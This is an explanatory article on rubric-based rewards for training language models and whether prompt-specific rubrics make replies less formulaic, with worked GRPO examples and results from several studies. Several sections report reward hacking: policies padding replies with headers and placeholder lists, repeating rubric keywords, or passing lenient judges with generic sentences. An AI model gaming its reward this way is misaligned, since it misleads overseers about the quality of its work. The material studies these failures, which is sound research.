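# Do finer, prompt-specific rubrics make models trained on them less formulaic?

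## What is a rubric reward, and when is an answer formulaic?

A rubric is a list of criteria for marking a piece of work. Teachers use rubrics to mark essays, and developers of large language models now use them in training. The model answers a question, a second model marks the answer against the rubric, and the mark serves as the reward in reinforcement learning, which makes the model more likely to repeat whatever scored well. Rubrics let developers use this training for tasks where no program can check the answer, such as advising a patient, writing a story or comforting someone who is grieving.

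Critics say rubric rewards make answers formulaic. A model that earns points for acknowledging the user's feelings can learn one sentence that works for every user. The usual remedy is a finer rubric. Developers write criteria for each prompt, reweight them, or revise them once the model has learned to exploit them. It is hard to establish whether answers then become less formulaic or formulaic in some new way, because a reply can resemble other replies in several respects at once.

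### How a rubric becomes a reward

*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) traces the rubric to educational measurement and sorts rubrics by how finely they divide the judgement. A holistic rubric gives one overall judgement, an analytic rubric gives a score for each dimension of quality, and an atomic rubric gives a yes or no for each of many small propositions. Reinforcement learning mostly uses atomic rubrics, which many papers call checklists.

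Suppose a user writes that they missed their father's funeral because a consulate refused their visa. A developer could score replies with general criteria that apply to any distressed user, such as "acknowledges the user's feelings" and "offers support". Or the developer could write a prompt-specific rubric with criteria that make sense only for this message, such as "addresses the guilt of having been absent".

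Suppose the model writes two replies. Reply A is "I'm so sorry for your loss. Your feelings are completely valid. I'm here for you if you want to talk." Reply B is "You may feel you let him down by not standing at the grave. You did try to get there, and a consulate turned you away."

| Rubric | Criterion | Weight | Reply A | Reply B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | Acknowledges the user's feelings | 3 | yes | yes |
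| General | Offers support | 2 | yes | no |
| | **Score on the general rubric** | | **1.00** | **0.60** |
| Prompt-specific | Addresses the guilt of having been absent | 3 | no | yes |
| Prompt-specific | Treats the visa refusal as the cause of the absence | 2 | no | yes |
| Prompt-specific | Suggests a way to mark the death from abroad | 1 | no | no |
| | **Score on the prompt-specific rubric** | | **0.00** | **0.83** |

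The scores come from a formula that Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, use and that most later work shares. The reward is the weighted fraction of criteria that the reply meets:

$$R = \frac{\sum_k w_k s_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

Here $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$, and $s_k$ is 1 if the reply meets it and 0 if not. For Reply B on the prompt-specific rubric, $R = (3 \cdot 1 + 2 \cdot 1 + 1 \cdot 0)/(3 + 2 + 1) = 5/6$, or about 0.83.

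The two rubrics rank the replies in opposite orders, which is why the finer one is appealing. But putting Reply A in front of Reply B raises the general score to 1.00 and leaves the prompt-specific score at 0.83. Neither rubric deducts points for stock phrases, so the finer one doesn't reward the policy for dropping those it already uses.

A developer can also add a penalty for faults. A criterion is presence-based if a reply meets it by containing something, and absence-based if a reply meets it by avoiding a fault. Gunjal and colleagues word absence-based criteria positively ("The response avoids misinformation"), so the formula doesn't need to change. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), a study of medical rubrics, gives faults a negative weight, divides the weighted total by the sum of the positive weights alone, and clips the result between 0 and 1.

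### The training loop

The experiment in *Rubrics as Rewards* covers medicine and science, and its loop has the parts that nearly every later system shares:

1. A prompt comes with its rubric. Gunjal and colleagues had two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3-mini, write the rubrics from reference answers, at an average of 7.5 criteria per question.
2. The policy, which is the model in training, writes several responses to that one prompt. Their policy, a small open model with seven billion parameters, wrote 16.
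3. The judge, another language model, reads each response and returns a verdict on every criterion.
4. The formula turns the verdicts into one reward per response.
5. An optimisation method compares the rewards and adjusts the policy.

At the third step, the judge may assess the criteria one at a time or all in a single call, as in *Rubric Dropout* (2026), a study of how policies exploit their judges. Gunjal and colleagues also tried showing the judge the whole rubric and asking for a single score from 1 to 10, so that the judge decides how much each criterion counts.

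For the last step most of these experiments use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). It looks only at how a response did against the other responses to the same prompt. If a group of $G$ responses earned the rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the advantage of response $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

The update makes the words of a response more probable if its advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative. An older method, PPO, trains an extra model to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, and the standard version adds a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. Suppose four replies to the funeral message score 0.83, 0.50, 0 and 0 on the prompt-specific rubric. Subtracting their mean, 0.33, from each score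 and dividing by their standard deviation, 0.35, gives advantages of +1.41, +0.47, −0.94 and −0.94.

When every reply in a group earns the same reward, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the prompt. *DAPO* (2025), a training system for tasks with checkable answers, discards such prompts and samples others. A short general rubric can cause this problem early in training. Once every reply acknowledges the feelings and offers the support, all of them score 1.00, and the reward neither improves the replies further nor removes the formulaic sentence that earned the points.

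Dividing by the standard deviation also removes the size of a difference. If three of four replies meet all the criteria and the fourth misses only the item of weight 1, the fourth has an advantage of −1.73. Its advantage would be the same if it had missed the entire rubric. A trivial criterion can therefore influence the policy as strongly as an important one when it is the only criterion on which the replies differ.

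The formula also gives every word in a reply the same advantage, so training reinforces a stock opening in a good reply as much as the sentence that met the criterion. It compares each reply only with other replies to the same prompt, so it doesn't penalize a phrase more for appearing in ten thousand replies across different prompts than for appearing in one.

### Checking the score from outside

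Reward hacking occurs when a policy raises its training score while moving away from the quality that score was meant to measure. To detect it, *Rubric Dropout* evaluates the policy every 20 training steps on prompts unlike those in training. The judge used in training gives each response a training score, and a stronger judge from a different model family gives it a reference score. A widening gap between the two scores suggests that the policy has learned to score well with one particular judge. The paper concedes that the stronger judge is not ground truth either.

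The training judge and the reference judge use the same rubric, so they share any fault in it. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* therefore adds rubric-free judging, in which a judge picks the better of two answers to the same prompt without being given any criteria. This can expose a bad rubric but not repetition across prompts, because the judge still sees only one prompt at a time. A reply may do well with all three judges even if the policy gives the same reply, word for word, to every other prompt.

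### From fixed principles to a rubric for each prompt

Early versions of the idea applied one list of criteria to every prompt. For *Constitutional AI* (2022), researchers at Anthropic wrote 16 principles about harmlessness and drew one at random each time a model compared two responses. These comparisons trained a preference model, which supplied the reward. By 2024 checklists were becoming more specific to the prompt. Chen and colleagues point to TICK, a method from that year that extracts checkable requirements from the instruction itself. In 2025 Gunjal and colleagues used rubrics for individual prompts directly as the reward in reinforcement learning. In *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026), Shan and Shao describe a constitution as a prior over criteria, fixed before anyone has seen a prompt, and a prompt-specific rubric as that prior updated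 once the prompt is known. They also note that the technical reports for DeepSeek-V4 and GLM-5, two commercial models, partly describe rubric-like criteria in training.

Much of the material for the experiments comes from two collections of rubrics. One is HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025. It holds 5,000 health conversations and 48,562 criteria from a project with 262 physicians, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*. It has criteria for each conversation and also a set of physician-consensus criteria, which test, for instance, whether a reply states an emergency referral clearly or buries it in text.

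The other collection, *RubricHub* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), contains rubrics that language models wrote for about 110,000 prompts in medicine, science, writing, instruction following and chat. The medicine and writing rubrics have more than 30 criteria per prompt. Several models draft criteria, given a sample response, and the drafts are then merged. A last step compares two strong responses to find harder criteria, so that good models do not all score near the maximum.

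### Three levels of formula

Replies are formulaic when they use the same wording, layout or order of tactics across different prompts, so one reply can't be formulaic by itself.

Stock phrases, which recur whatever the prompt is about, are the easiest sign of a formulaic answer to spot. *Constitutional AI* reports that models trained for too long added boilerplate such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to their answers to most red-team prompts, which are messages that testers write to provoke harmful output. Asked whether white people are superior to other races, one such model rejected the idea at length, then assured the questioner of their worth and offered to listen. Shan and Shao describe a cruder form, in which the policy repeats the rubric's keywords and says that it has ensured safety.

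Layout covers headings, bullet points, bold type, the number of paragraphs and length. A policy might answer the funeral message under the headings "What you may be feeling" and "Things that can help", with three bullets below each, and use the same layout for everyone else. Shan and Shao warn that rewards correlated with length or style can favour long or well-formatted text that is no better in substance.

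The order of tactics is the hardest to see. A tactic is what a sentence does for the person it addresses, such as validating a feeling, paraphrasing what they said, giving advice or asking a question. When the same tactics recur in the same order, the replies follow a template even if no two share a phrase. *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) found one such template in most of the supportive replies collected from six models, while replies by people varied more. Readers like these replies, as the title indicates. This is a reason to distinguish formula from reward hacking, because a reply can follow a template and still be one that people honestly prefer when asked about it on its own.

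Answers can be formulaic at one level but not at another. Suppose a second user writes that they have failed a nursing exam twice. The policy's reply to the bereaved user is: "Guilt is a hard thing to carry when an official made the decision. Most people who miss a parent's burial feel some of it. Write down what you would have said at the grave." Its reply to the nursing student is: "Failing again after that much revision is humiliating. Plenty of nurses on any ward have a resit they never mention. Ask to see your marked paper before you book another date."

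A search for shared phrases would find almost nothing in these two replies, but they have the same layout and order of tactics. Each is a single paragraph of three sentences that names an emotion, says that others have been through the same thing, and then sets a task. A policy could also repeat a stock phrase while varying its tactics. For example, it could open both replies with "I'm so sorry you're going through this," then ask the bereaved user what their father was like but give the student practical help right away.

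### Relocation

Relocation occurs when a remedy removes one formulaic habit and another takes its place. Suppose the policy has learned Reply A from the general rubric and sends it to everybody. The developer switches to prompt-specific rubrics that penalize the old phrases, and "your feelings are completely valid" disappears. The bereaved user now reads, "It makes sense that you feel guilty about missing the funeral, but a visa decision says nothing about your love for him." The student reads, "It makes sense that you feel ashamed about the exam, but a mark says nothing about the nurse you will be." Both replies follow the same new template, but a count of the old phrase would show only that it had disappeared.

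The new rubrics may even have taught the new habit. The criteria "addresses the guilt of having been absent" and "addresses the shame of failing twice" look like one general criterion with blanks for the emotion and the event. A language model usually writes the rubrics, and any writer who produces thousands of them can fall into such a pattern. Li and colleagues observed that rubrics generated from the prompt alone tend to become generic, which is why their method also supplies a sample response. The sample keeps a criterion relevant to its prompt, but it doesn't guarantee that the criteria for different prompts reward different approaches.

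Factual criteria are harder to meet with stock sentences. One medical rubric from Gunjal and colleagues concerns a patient with severe acidosis and requires the answer to recommend about 150 milliequivalents of sodium bicarbonate over the first four hours. No all-purpose sentence contains that figure, and the next patient needs a different one. But a fill-in-the-blank sentence can meet a criterion about guilt, so success with prompt-specific rubrics in medicine or science is weak evidence about their effect on empathy or fairness.

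To tell relocation from a real reduction, an experimenter has to collect the policy's replies to the same unseen prompts before and after the remedy, and measure repetition in wording, layout and tactics each time. The wording measure could be the share of replies that contain word sequences common to many prompts. The layout measure could be how often the same arrangement of headings, lists and paragraphs recurs. To measure tactics, someone has to label the tactic in each sentence and calculate what share of replies follow the most common sequences of tactics. Repetition has been reduced if it falls on at least one measure and rises on none, and relocated if it falls on one but rises on another. The experimenter should also measure replies that people wrote to the same prompts, since some repeated patterns are sensible. Most people, for example, offer condolences before advice.

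Labels catch only the habits that someone thought to label. *RAGEN-2* (2026), a study of AI agents in training, uses a measure that doesn't require labels. For each text the policy produced, it compares the probability the policy assigns to that text given its original prompt with the average probability across all the prompts in the batch. The gap is an estimate of the mutual information between prompt and text, which is how much the text reveals about the prompt it came from. When the gap is close to zero, the text could have come from any prompt in the batch.

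*RAGEN-2* applied the measure to agents' reasoning. Applied directly to replies, it would overrate a template with filled-in blanks, because words like "visa" and "funeral" identify the prompt even when the rest of the sentence is mechanical. Applying the measure to the sequence of tactics, without the words, would avoid this problem. It would also distinguish tactics that vary with the user's situation from tactics that vary regardless of it. A policy that shuffled its tactics at random would produce many different sequences, but none of them would reveal whether the user had missed a funeral or failed an exam.

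## How does a criterion shared by many prompts produce a template?

If the same sentence meets a general criterion on every prompt graded on it, the policy can earn reward across the whole training set without tailoring the sentence to any user.

### One phrase on a hundred prompts

Suppose a developer trains a policy on messages from a hundred distressed users, and each message has a rubric of five equally weighted criteria. One criterion, "acknowledges the user's feelings", appears in all hundred rubrics. The other four in each rubric are specific to its message. For example, "treats the visa refusal as the cause of the absence" appears only in the rubric for the message about the funeral. Each criterion a reply meets adds 0.2 to its reward.

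"Your feelings are completely valid" meets the general criterion on every prompt, so in one pass through the 100 prompts it adds 100 × 0.2 = 20 to the total reward. A sentence about the visa refusal adds 0.2 once, so the policy would need a hundred different details to gain as much. If each rubric had three general criteria, three stock sentences would raise every reply's score to 0.60 even if it mentioned nothing the user had said.

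The hundredfold difference comes entirely from repetition, because GRPO treats the two sentences alike on any one prompt. Suppose the replies in a group score the same except on one criterion, which a share $p$ of them meet. The weight of the criterion cancels, and the advantages are

$$A_{\text{met}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}}, \qquad A_{\text{missed}} = -\sqrt{\frac{p}{1-p}}$$

If one reply in 16 contains the stock phrase, its advantage is +3.87, the same as for a lone reply that mentions the visa refusal. But the policy uses the same parameters for every prompt, so an update that favours the phrase on one message makes it more likely on the other ninety-nine, where it earns reward again. An update that favours mentioning a visa doesn't increase reward on the message from the student who failed an exam.

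This count overstates the contrast somewhat. The policy can also learn a general habit from specific criteria, that of picking out what is unusual in a message, and this habit would earn reward on all hundred. It is harder to learn, because the policy must first produce a good specific sentence by chance. *RuACT* (2026) tracked individual criteria while training Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on medical prompts. In 25.19% of cases, no reply in the group met the criterion. For 100 such criteria, the untrained model succeeded in 1.13% of fresh replies, but in 91.25% when the criterion was in the prompt. The model could clearly meet many criteria that it rarely met without being told them, though the paper doesn't separate general criteria from specific ones here.

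Rubrics written for individual prompts can still share criteria. *Rubric Dropout* gives the examples "uses clear language" and "well-organized", which recur across prompts in large collections because nobody can keep every criterion specific at that scale. Rubrics written by a model can also become more general as the model is trained. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) compared such a model's rubrics before and after reinforcement learning, and found that criteria describing general qualities had replaced constraints tied to the prompt.

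### Why the phrase stays

As the acknowledgement spreads, the reward for including it shrinks and the penalty for omitting it grows. When half the replies in a group contain it, GRPO gives those replies an advantage of +1 and the others −1. When 15 of 16 contain it, those 15 get +0.26 each and the remaining reply gets −3.87.

Once all 16 replies contain the phrase, the criterion adds the same 0.2 to every reward and cancels out, even if the replies still differ on the other four criteria. *RuACT* points out that changing the criterion's weight makes no difference. If one reply replaces the phrase with "You may feel you let him down by not standing at the grave," it also acknowledges the user's feelings and gets the same 0.2, so the criterion doesn't favour it over the phrase. If another reply drops the phrase without replacing it, it scores below the group and becomes less probable. The penalty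 for drift, where GRPO includes it, may pull replies back towards the model's earlier wording, but it doesn't favour a sentence fitted to the user.

Such criteria are common. In the same medical training, every reply in the group met the criterion in 35.69% of 122,768 observations. A separate judge that graded how well the replies met such a criterion, on a scale from 0 to 1, still found differences in 71% of cases, though this judge was also a language model and not a physician. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) reports a similar pattern for whole rubrics. When all replies in a group earned the same reward, that reward was 0.8 or above in 95.5% of groups, so the rubrics had become too easy for the policy.

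Rewarding stock phrases can also make specific content less likely. Suppose a rubric has two general criteria and three specific ones. Three replies meet only the general criteria, using a stock acknowledgement and a stock offer of support, and each scores 0.40. A fourth omits both phrases but meets one specific criterion by explaining that the visa refusal caused the absence, and scores 0.20. The fourth reply's advantage is −1.73, so the update makes that explanation less probable. *CriPO* (2026) warns that a single reward for the whole reply may penalize useful behaviour in this way.

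A lenient judge makes generic sentences even more valuable. Fan and Yoon (2026), in *MetaRubric*, took 1,000 replies to medical prompts that had each earned credit for some criterion. They had a stronger model delete everything that met the criterion and keep the generic statements. GPT-4o-mini, a cheap and widely used judge, still gave credit in 82.0% of cases, and a newer judge, GPT-5.4-mini, did so in 69.8%. These figures cover only criteria for which the full reply had already earned credit, so they are not the odds that any generic sentence will pass. But generic sentences can earn some of the reward meant for specific content. Much of the reward is open to this, since *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that presence-based criteria carry 90.2% of the weight in the rubrics it examined.

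A habit can even spread to prompts on which it was never rewarded. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes one case in ChatGPT. Training for the "Nerdy" personality that ChatGPT offered users included a reward for its playful style. In 76.2% of the datasets that OpenAI audited, this reward favoured answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" over answers to the same problem without them. Nerdy replies made up only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but contained 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin". As training went on, mentions of goblins and gremlins also became more common in answers given without the Nerdy prompt, at nearly the same relative rate.

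OpenAI says it reused the model's own answers as examples in later training, which made the habit stronger. It removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data, but the habit persisted in GPT-5.5, which had started training before OpenAI found the cause. OpenAI doesn't describe the reward as a rubric, so this is a parallel case. An odd noun is also much easier to trace than a recurring order of tactics.

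### Refusals written to specification

The first well-documented use of shared criteria as a direct reward concerned refusals. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) broke a simplified version of OpenAI's rules for unsafe requests into 21 yes-or-no propositions about a reply. When a request calls for a flat refusal, such as one for bomb-making instructions, the ideal reply briefly apologizes and says it can't comply, without criticizing the user or adding anything else. Few replies meet all these criteria at once, and each proposition comes with sample wording, such as "I'm sorry" for the apology and "I can't help with that" for the inability to comply.

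A grader model estimated the probability that each proposition was true of a reply. Mu and colleagues combined these probabilities in a weighted sum, with the weights fitted so that ideal refusals would score higher than flawed ones. They added the result to the score from an ordinary reward model for helpfulness and trained the policy with PPO. About 2,500 training prompts called for a flat refusal, and all of them shared the same propositions, so a sentence that satisfied the propositions for one prompt also satisfied them for the others.

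The published samples look consistent with the arithmetic. The trained model gave the same answer to a request for malicious code and, in a separate conversation, a request for bomb instructions: "My apologies, but I cannot help with that request." A user who asked about suicide got a longer reply that offered sympathy and recommended seeing a professional, but it ended in nearly the same words: "Unfortunately, I cannot help with that request." Mu and colleagues classed all three replies as ideal.

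A comparison model trained on human ratings instead of the rule-based reward also answered both requests with the same sentence, "Sorry, but I can't help you with that." The annotators' instructions gave the top mark to the same kind of short refusal. In medium-sized models, 93.8% of flat refusals from the human-rated version had the ideal style, compared with 76.7% for the rule-based version and none for a model trained on helpfulness alone. The uniformity seems to come from the shared specification, whether a grader or people apply it. Two requests are too few to tell how often either model repeated itself word for word.

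A uniform refusal does little harm when someone asks for help making a bomb, and the developers wanted a brief one. The suicide prompt is different because the propositions for such messages require an apology that acknowledges the user's emotional state, gentle encouragement to seek help and a referral to professionals, which are nearly all the tactics of a complete supportive reply. Mu and colleagues expected their method to suit behaviour that divides into explicit, easily judged rules, and to be harder to apply to subjective work such as writing a good essay. According to The Decoder's *Rule-Based Rewards*, OpenAI says it has used the method in its safety training since GPT-4.

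### What happens when criteria drop out at random

If a template grows because the same criteria earn reward at every step, changing the criteria from step to step should slow its growth. *Rubric Dropout* tests this with Qwen3 models of 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, trained with GRPO on medical and science prompts from RubricHub. The rubrics averaged about 30 criteria for medical prompts and 27 for science prompts. GPT-4o-mini judged responses during training, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs 20 times as much, supplied the reference score. The test sets were the 1,000 prompts of HealthBench-Hard for medicine and 368 scholarly questions from ResearchQA for science.

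The first runs used no dropout. On medicine, the 8B model's training and reference scores rose together at first. The reference score peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then fell, while the training score kept rising to 72%. The gap between them widened from 29 to 44 points. On science, the reference score fell about 22 points from its peak by step 600.

A training judge that was merely generous would raise its own scores by a constant amount and could not make the reference judge's scores fall. The reference judge might have become less reliable as the policy's style changed. The researchers concede that the scores alone can't exclude this, but the text of the replies makes it less likely. Late replies consisted largely of repeated headers and placeholder lists, which met criteria about structure but added little content. On the science prompts, every late reply ran to the length limit. These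 replies were formulaic in their layout, and much more crudely so than a reply that uses a stock condolence.

Rubric dropout removes a new random selection of criteria from the reward at each training step, usually 30% or 50% of them, and always keeps at least three. All 16 replies to a prompt are scored with the same reduced rubric so that their scores are comparable. Testing uses the full rubric.

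It is less obvious why this should help. At 50% dropout, the stock phrase in the example above earns reward on about 50 of the hundred prompts instead of 100, but the visa sentence also loses its reward half the time. The ratio is still a hundred to one. What changes is how steadily each reply earns its lead. Let $\delta_k$ be the reply's verdict on criterion $k$ minus the group's average verdict, and let $f$ be the probability of dropping a criterion. Before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the reply's lead over its group, $u$, has the following mean and variance across the random selections:

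$$\mathbb{E}[u] = (1-f)\sum_k w_k\delta_k, \qquad \text{Var}[u] = f(1-f)\sum_k w_k^2\delta_k^2$$

With criteria of weight 1 and $f = 0.5$, a reply that leads its group on a single criterion met by only 4 of the 16 replies has $\delta = 0.75$. A reply in another group that leads on three criteria, each met by 12 of the 16 replies, has $\delta = 0.25$ on each. With dropout, both have an average lead of 0.375, but the first reply's lead is either 0.75 or 0, with a standard deviation of 0.375, while the second's has a standard deviation of only 0.22. Dropout therefore makes the signal noisier for a reply that depends on one criterion than for a reply that is better on several. The researchers offer this as intuition and do not claim to have established it as the cause.

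Dropping a criterion has no effect once every reply contains the stock phrase, because $\delta$ is then zero for that criterion. Dropout can slow the policy in acquiring a phrase, and it can spare the occasional reply that omits one, but it does not train the policy to stop using a phrase that every reply already contains.

Large rubrics also contain duplicate criteria, which makes dropout less effective. In a medical rubric about an elbow injury in small children, one criterion requires the reply to note that the injury becomes rare after certain ages, and another requires a section titled "Upper Age Limit" with the same information. If three duplicate criteria are each dropped independently half the time, the requirement they share disappears only one time in eight. Block dropout groups similarly worded criteria and drops each group as a unit, so the shared requirement disappears half the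 time.

### What dropout changed

The table gives the average reference score, in per cent, over steps 400 to 600, after the undropped runs had begun to decline.

| Test set | Model size | No dropout | 30% dropout | 50% dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 8B | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| Medicine | 4B | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| Medicine | 1.7B | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| Science | 8B | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
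| Science | 4B | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| Science | 1.7B | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

The largest gains from dropout are 3 points in medicine and 7 in science. Peak scores hardly differed, so dropout mainly preserved part of the quality that the other runs later lost. On science, the 8B model trained without dropout fell 21.5 points from its peak, while the models with 30% and 50% dropout fell 18.0 and 16.4. The policy with dropout kept its lead in runs of two full passes through the data. More dropout is not always better, since at 60% the medical score fell slightly below that of the run without dropout. *Rubric Dropout* also reports that POW3R, a method that reweights criteria, did worse than dropout.

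Nearly every figure comes from a single training run. The exception is the 4B medical model with 50% dropout, which the researchers trained twice. One run scored 26.2%, which is the source of the 3-point gain. The other scored 23.1%, about the same as the model without dropout. Chance alone can evidently move a medical score by three points, so the medical gains could be noise. The science gains at 8B are more than twice as large and appear at both dropout rates.

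The results for block dropout have a similar problem. It beat random dropout in all six reported comparisons, by 0.8 to 2.8 points, but the 2.8-point gain was over the weaker of those two medical runs. Both block-dropout runs at that size scored lower than the stronger one.

At step 600, the training judge passed the 8B science policies at almost the same rate with dropout (88.3%) as without it (89.5%). The reference judge confirmed more of the criteria with 50% dropout (53.4%) than without it (46.0%). The gains varied by type of criterion, and this variation is more informative than the averages. Pass rates rose from 41.9% to 55.9% on criteria that require a comparison and from 52.4% to 64.8% on those that require a limitation, but by only about 4 points on those that require an example. In medicine, the largest rise was in context-awareness, which covers how well a reply responds to the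 user's circumstances. It rose from 31.3% to 44.0%, while communication barely changed.

The accumulation argument predicts this, since a template can satisfy criteria about presentation but is harder to fit to an individual patient. But the jump in context-awareness appears in only one of the four medical runs with dropout for which the paper reports this breakdown. In the other three, the 8B model gained 2.5 points with 30% dropout, and the 4B model gained half a point with 50% dropout and lost about 7 points with 30%.

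The paper uses entropy to gauge how varied the replies themselves are. Entropy measures how widely a policy spreads its probability over possible next words. Averaged over steps 300 to 600, the 8B science policy had an entropy of 0.295 without dropout, 0.347 with random dropout and 0.356 with block dropout. The order was the same for the medical policies, but the differences were smaller.

Entropy measures how formulaic replies are only indirectly. A policy can have high entropy because it swaps synonyms inside a fixed sequence of tactics. It can also have low entropy while giving each patient a different correct answer, if it assigns each of those answers a high probability. The undropped science replies also repeated themselves until they reached the length limit. Repetition within a single reply is easy to predict, so some of the difference in entropy may have little to do with how similar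 the replies are to each other. The researchers did not count shared phrases, layouts or tactics across prompts.

The experiment supports the claim that an unchanging rubric contributes to the decline, most convincingly on science prompts with the largest model. It doesn't isolate the effect of sharing a criterion across prompts, because dropout removes general and specific criteria at the same rate. A direct test would remove only the shared criteria. It would also need prompts outside medicine and science. In those fields, the stronger reference judge can check for missing facts or a missing comparison, but in a reply to someone grieving, it may score the template as highly as the weaker judge does. Both scores would then rise while the replies became more alike.

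## Do criteria written for each prompt train better models than general ones?

Models trained on prompt-specific rubrics score higher on most benchmarks than models trained on general criteria. The gain varies a lot with how the judge applies the criteria and with the information used to write them. Only two of the three main experiments included a general rubric as a baseline, and none measured how often the trained models repeat themselves.

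### One general rubric against thousands of specific ones

Gunjal and colleagues ran the most direct comparison. They had language models use reference answers to write a separate rubric for each of about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science questions. Each criterion had a label that set its weight: essential (1.0), important (0.7), optional (0.3) or pitfall (0.8). The general rubric applied the same equally weighted criteria to every question. A later version of the paper lists four criteria for the general rubric: the response is correct, answers every essential part of the question, is concise, and meets the user's practical needs.

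The tests were 1,000 HealthBench conversations and GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. In further baselines, the judge rated replies from 1 to 10 without a rubric, or rated them against the reference answer. Where a table cell has two percentages, the first is for rubrics written by o3-mini and the second is for rubrics written by GPT-4o.

| Reward used in training | HealthBench | GPQA-Diamond |
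|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 8.2 | 30.3 |
| Plain rating | 24.9 | 34.1 |
| Rating against the reference answer | 31.6 | 37.8 |
| General rubric, criteria scored separately | 24.7 | 34.9 |
| Prompt-specific rubric, criteria scored separately | 25.6 / 29.8 | 33.3 / 30.3 |
| Prompt-specific rubric, whole list judged at once | 31.1 / 31.9 | 38.6 / 36.6 |

When the judge scored each criterion separately, models trained on prompt-specific rubrics scored 1 to 5 points higher than those trained on the general rubric in medicine, but lower in science. With GPT-4o's rubrics, the model trained on science scored the same as the untrained model. Prompt-specific rubrics did better in both fields only when the judge read the whole list and gave a single rating. That comparison changes both the criteria and the scoring method, so it can't show which change helped. The science scores also varied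 between repeated evaluations, with standard deviations of 2 to 5 points, so the lead over the general rubric in science could be noise.

In the first version of their paper, Gunjal and colleagues claimed relative gains of up to 28% in medicine and 13% in science over plain ratings. In the version published at ICLR in 2026, they claim 31% and 7%.

The paper's best evidence for specific criteria is a second experiment that changed only the rubric. The policy trained on HealthBench prompts, and the judge was always given the full list of criteria. The policy scored 29.0% when trained with the general rubric and 37.2% when trained with the prompt-specific ones.

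Part of that gain probably comes from the reference answers, which the general rubric did not use. In a companion experiment, rubrics written by o3-mini led to a score of 35.9% when it had seen reference answers and 32.0% when it had not. The general rubric scored 29.0%, which suggests that specificity alone adds about 3 points and the reference answers another 4. Rubrics that GPT-4o wrote without reference answers led to a score of 34.2%, which would put the gain from specificity at about 5 points. These estimates are rough because the same kind of full rubric scored 37.2% in one experiment and 35.9% in the other.

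HealthBench also favours specific criteria, because it grades each conversation against criteria written for that conversation. A policy that has learned to cover many separate points will do well on such a test. GPQA-Diamond doesn't have this bias, and the advantage of specific criteria there was small and uncertain.

The general rubric in this experiment also differs from the criteria that produce stock condolences, because no stock sentence makes every medical answer correct. It may have done badly because it was too vague to guide the judge, which wouldn't make the policy trained on it more repetitive. One of its four criteria is that answers be concise, without needless repetition. The paper doesn't report repetition across prompts for either policy, and it lists the lack of a controlled analysis of reward hacking as a limitation.

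### Checklists for everyday requests

Most requests to a chatbot come without a reference answer. In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025) drew their criteria from the requests themselves. They had four small models answer 130,000 instructions from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with language models. A larger model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, used these answers, which varied in quality, to write a checklist for each instruction of the ways an answer could fail, and gave each item a weight from 0 to 100. For a request to translate a greeting into Spanish, one item is whether the text is in Spanish and another is whether the translation is accurate and complete.

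The simpler method is to ask a model for a checklist without showing it any answers. A policy trained with checklists made this way did worse on two of three benchmarks and equally well on the third.

The larger model also served as the judge. It scored every item 25 times, on a scale from 0 to 100, to average out chance variation. Language models are poor at some exact checks, such as whether a text contains the letter R at least three times. For these items, the model wrote a short program, and the program's result was averaged with the judge's score.

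Viswanathan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with direct preference optimization (DPO) rather than GRPO. Before training, the model generated two replies to each prompt, and the researchers kept the 40% of pairs that differed most on at least one checklist item. DPO then made the higher-scoring reply in each pair more probable relative to the other. Because the model generates no new replies for the judge during training, it has less opportunity than a GRPO policy to learn to exploit a weakness in the checklist.

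In the baseline with general criteria, the same judge rated replies from 1 to 5 on instruction following, helpfulness, truthfulness and honesty. In another baseline, the judge gave an overall score without any criteria. FollowBench, InFoBench and IFEval test whether a model obeys explicit constraints, while Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval measure how often its answers to ordinary requests beat those of a version of GPT-4.

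| Benchmark | Before training | Judge without criteria | Four general criteria | Checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FollowBench, all constraints met | 71.4 | 70.3 | 72.6 | 75.3 |
| InFoBench | 78.1 | 76.1 | 80.0 | 84.1 |
| IFEval, average | 77.3 | 75.2 | 74.6 | 78.6 |
| Arena-Hard | 51.3 | 51.0 | 52.8 | 54.6 |
| Arena-Hard, corrected for style | 42.8 | 44.4 | 47.9 | 48.4 |
| AlpacaEval | 33.5 | 28.8 | 33.7 | 36.2 |
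| AlpacaEval, corrected for length | 36.2 | 33.4 | 38.7 | 37.1 |

Checklist training raised scores by 4 points on FollowBench, 6 on InFoBench and 3 on Arena-Hard. Training on the four general criteria produced part of each gain, but checklist training still scored 2.7, 4.1 and 1.8 points higher. The FollowBench lead may be larger than 2.7 points, because the general criteria's printed scores for the benchmark's five levels average 70.1, not 72.6.

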